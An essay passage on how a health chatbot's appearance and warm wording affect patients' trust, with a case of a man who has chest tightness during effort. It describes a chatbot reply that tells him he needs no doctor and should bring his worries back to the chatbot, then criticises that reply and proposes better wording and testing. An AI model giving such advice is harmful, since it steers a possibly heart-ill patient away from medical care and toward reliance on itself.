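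Under the first policy, this reply appears beside a plain grey circle. He sees no doctor's face to trust, but the reply still says that he does not need a doctor and should bring his worries back to the chatbot. He also has no easy way to check the diagnosis.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warm wording made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. It could have the same effect here, and the grey circle would not prevent it. But the experiment used trivia questions, and people may be more careful about their hearts.

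A better reply would say that the chatbot cannot examine him, that tightness during effort can come from the heart, and that he should speak to a doctor today. It would also tell him to call emergency services if the tightness comes on at rest or does not go away. This is more useful than a standard warning, which he would soon learn to ignore because it appears under every answer, including advice about dry skin.

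An expressive character could help him describe the problem, for example by pointing to places on a drawing of the chest. It would need to look serious when the symptom is serious, because a cheerful face beside an urgent instruction could make the danger seem smaller.

A realistic human figure is a riskier choice, particularly in a white coat. A doctor's clothes could give software the kind of authority that Robinette and colleagues' emergency robot seemed to have, and would add as much authority to a wrong diagnosis as to a correct one. A human figure that signs is still worth offering, because a deaf patient may understand signing better than written advice. The figure can sign in ordinary clothes and without claiming medical qualifications.

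A patient who can choose any appearance for a chatbot might make it look like his old family doctor and trust it for that reason. A health service could let him choose text, speech or signing, and adjust the size and speed, without letting him make the chatbot look like someone he already trusts. Those settings provide most of the accessibility benefits.

*Humanizing Machines* warns that overly emotional healthcare chatbots can lead vulnerable people to trust them too much, though it also cites research in which humanlike agents helped patients follow advice. A little sympathy may be worth keeping if it helps a patient reach a doctor. Microsoft took a more direct approach with Copilot's health features, released alongside Mico. They tied answers to sources such as Harvard Health and helped users find a suitable doctor. Copilot can still misapply a source to a particular patient, but users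 can check the source, and a doctor can examine them.

For this chatbot, an abstract appearance by default, with optional speech and signing, seems the safest starting point, provided that the company fixes the wording first. The company could then test the design by giving volunteers simulated cases and counting how many would seek urgent care when the case requires it and how many would when it doesn't, since ratings of warmth or trust wouldn't measure either.
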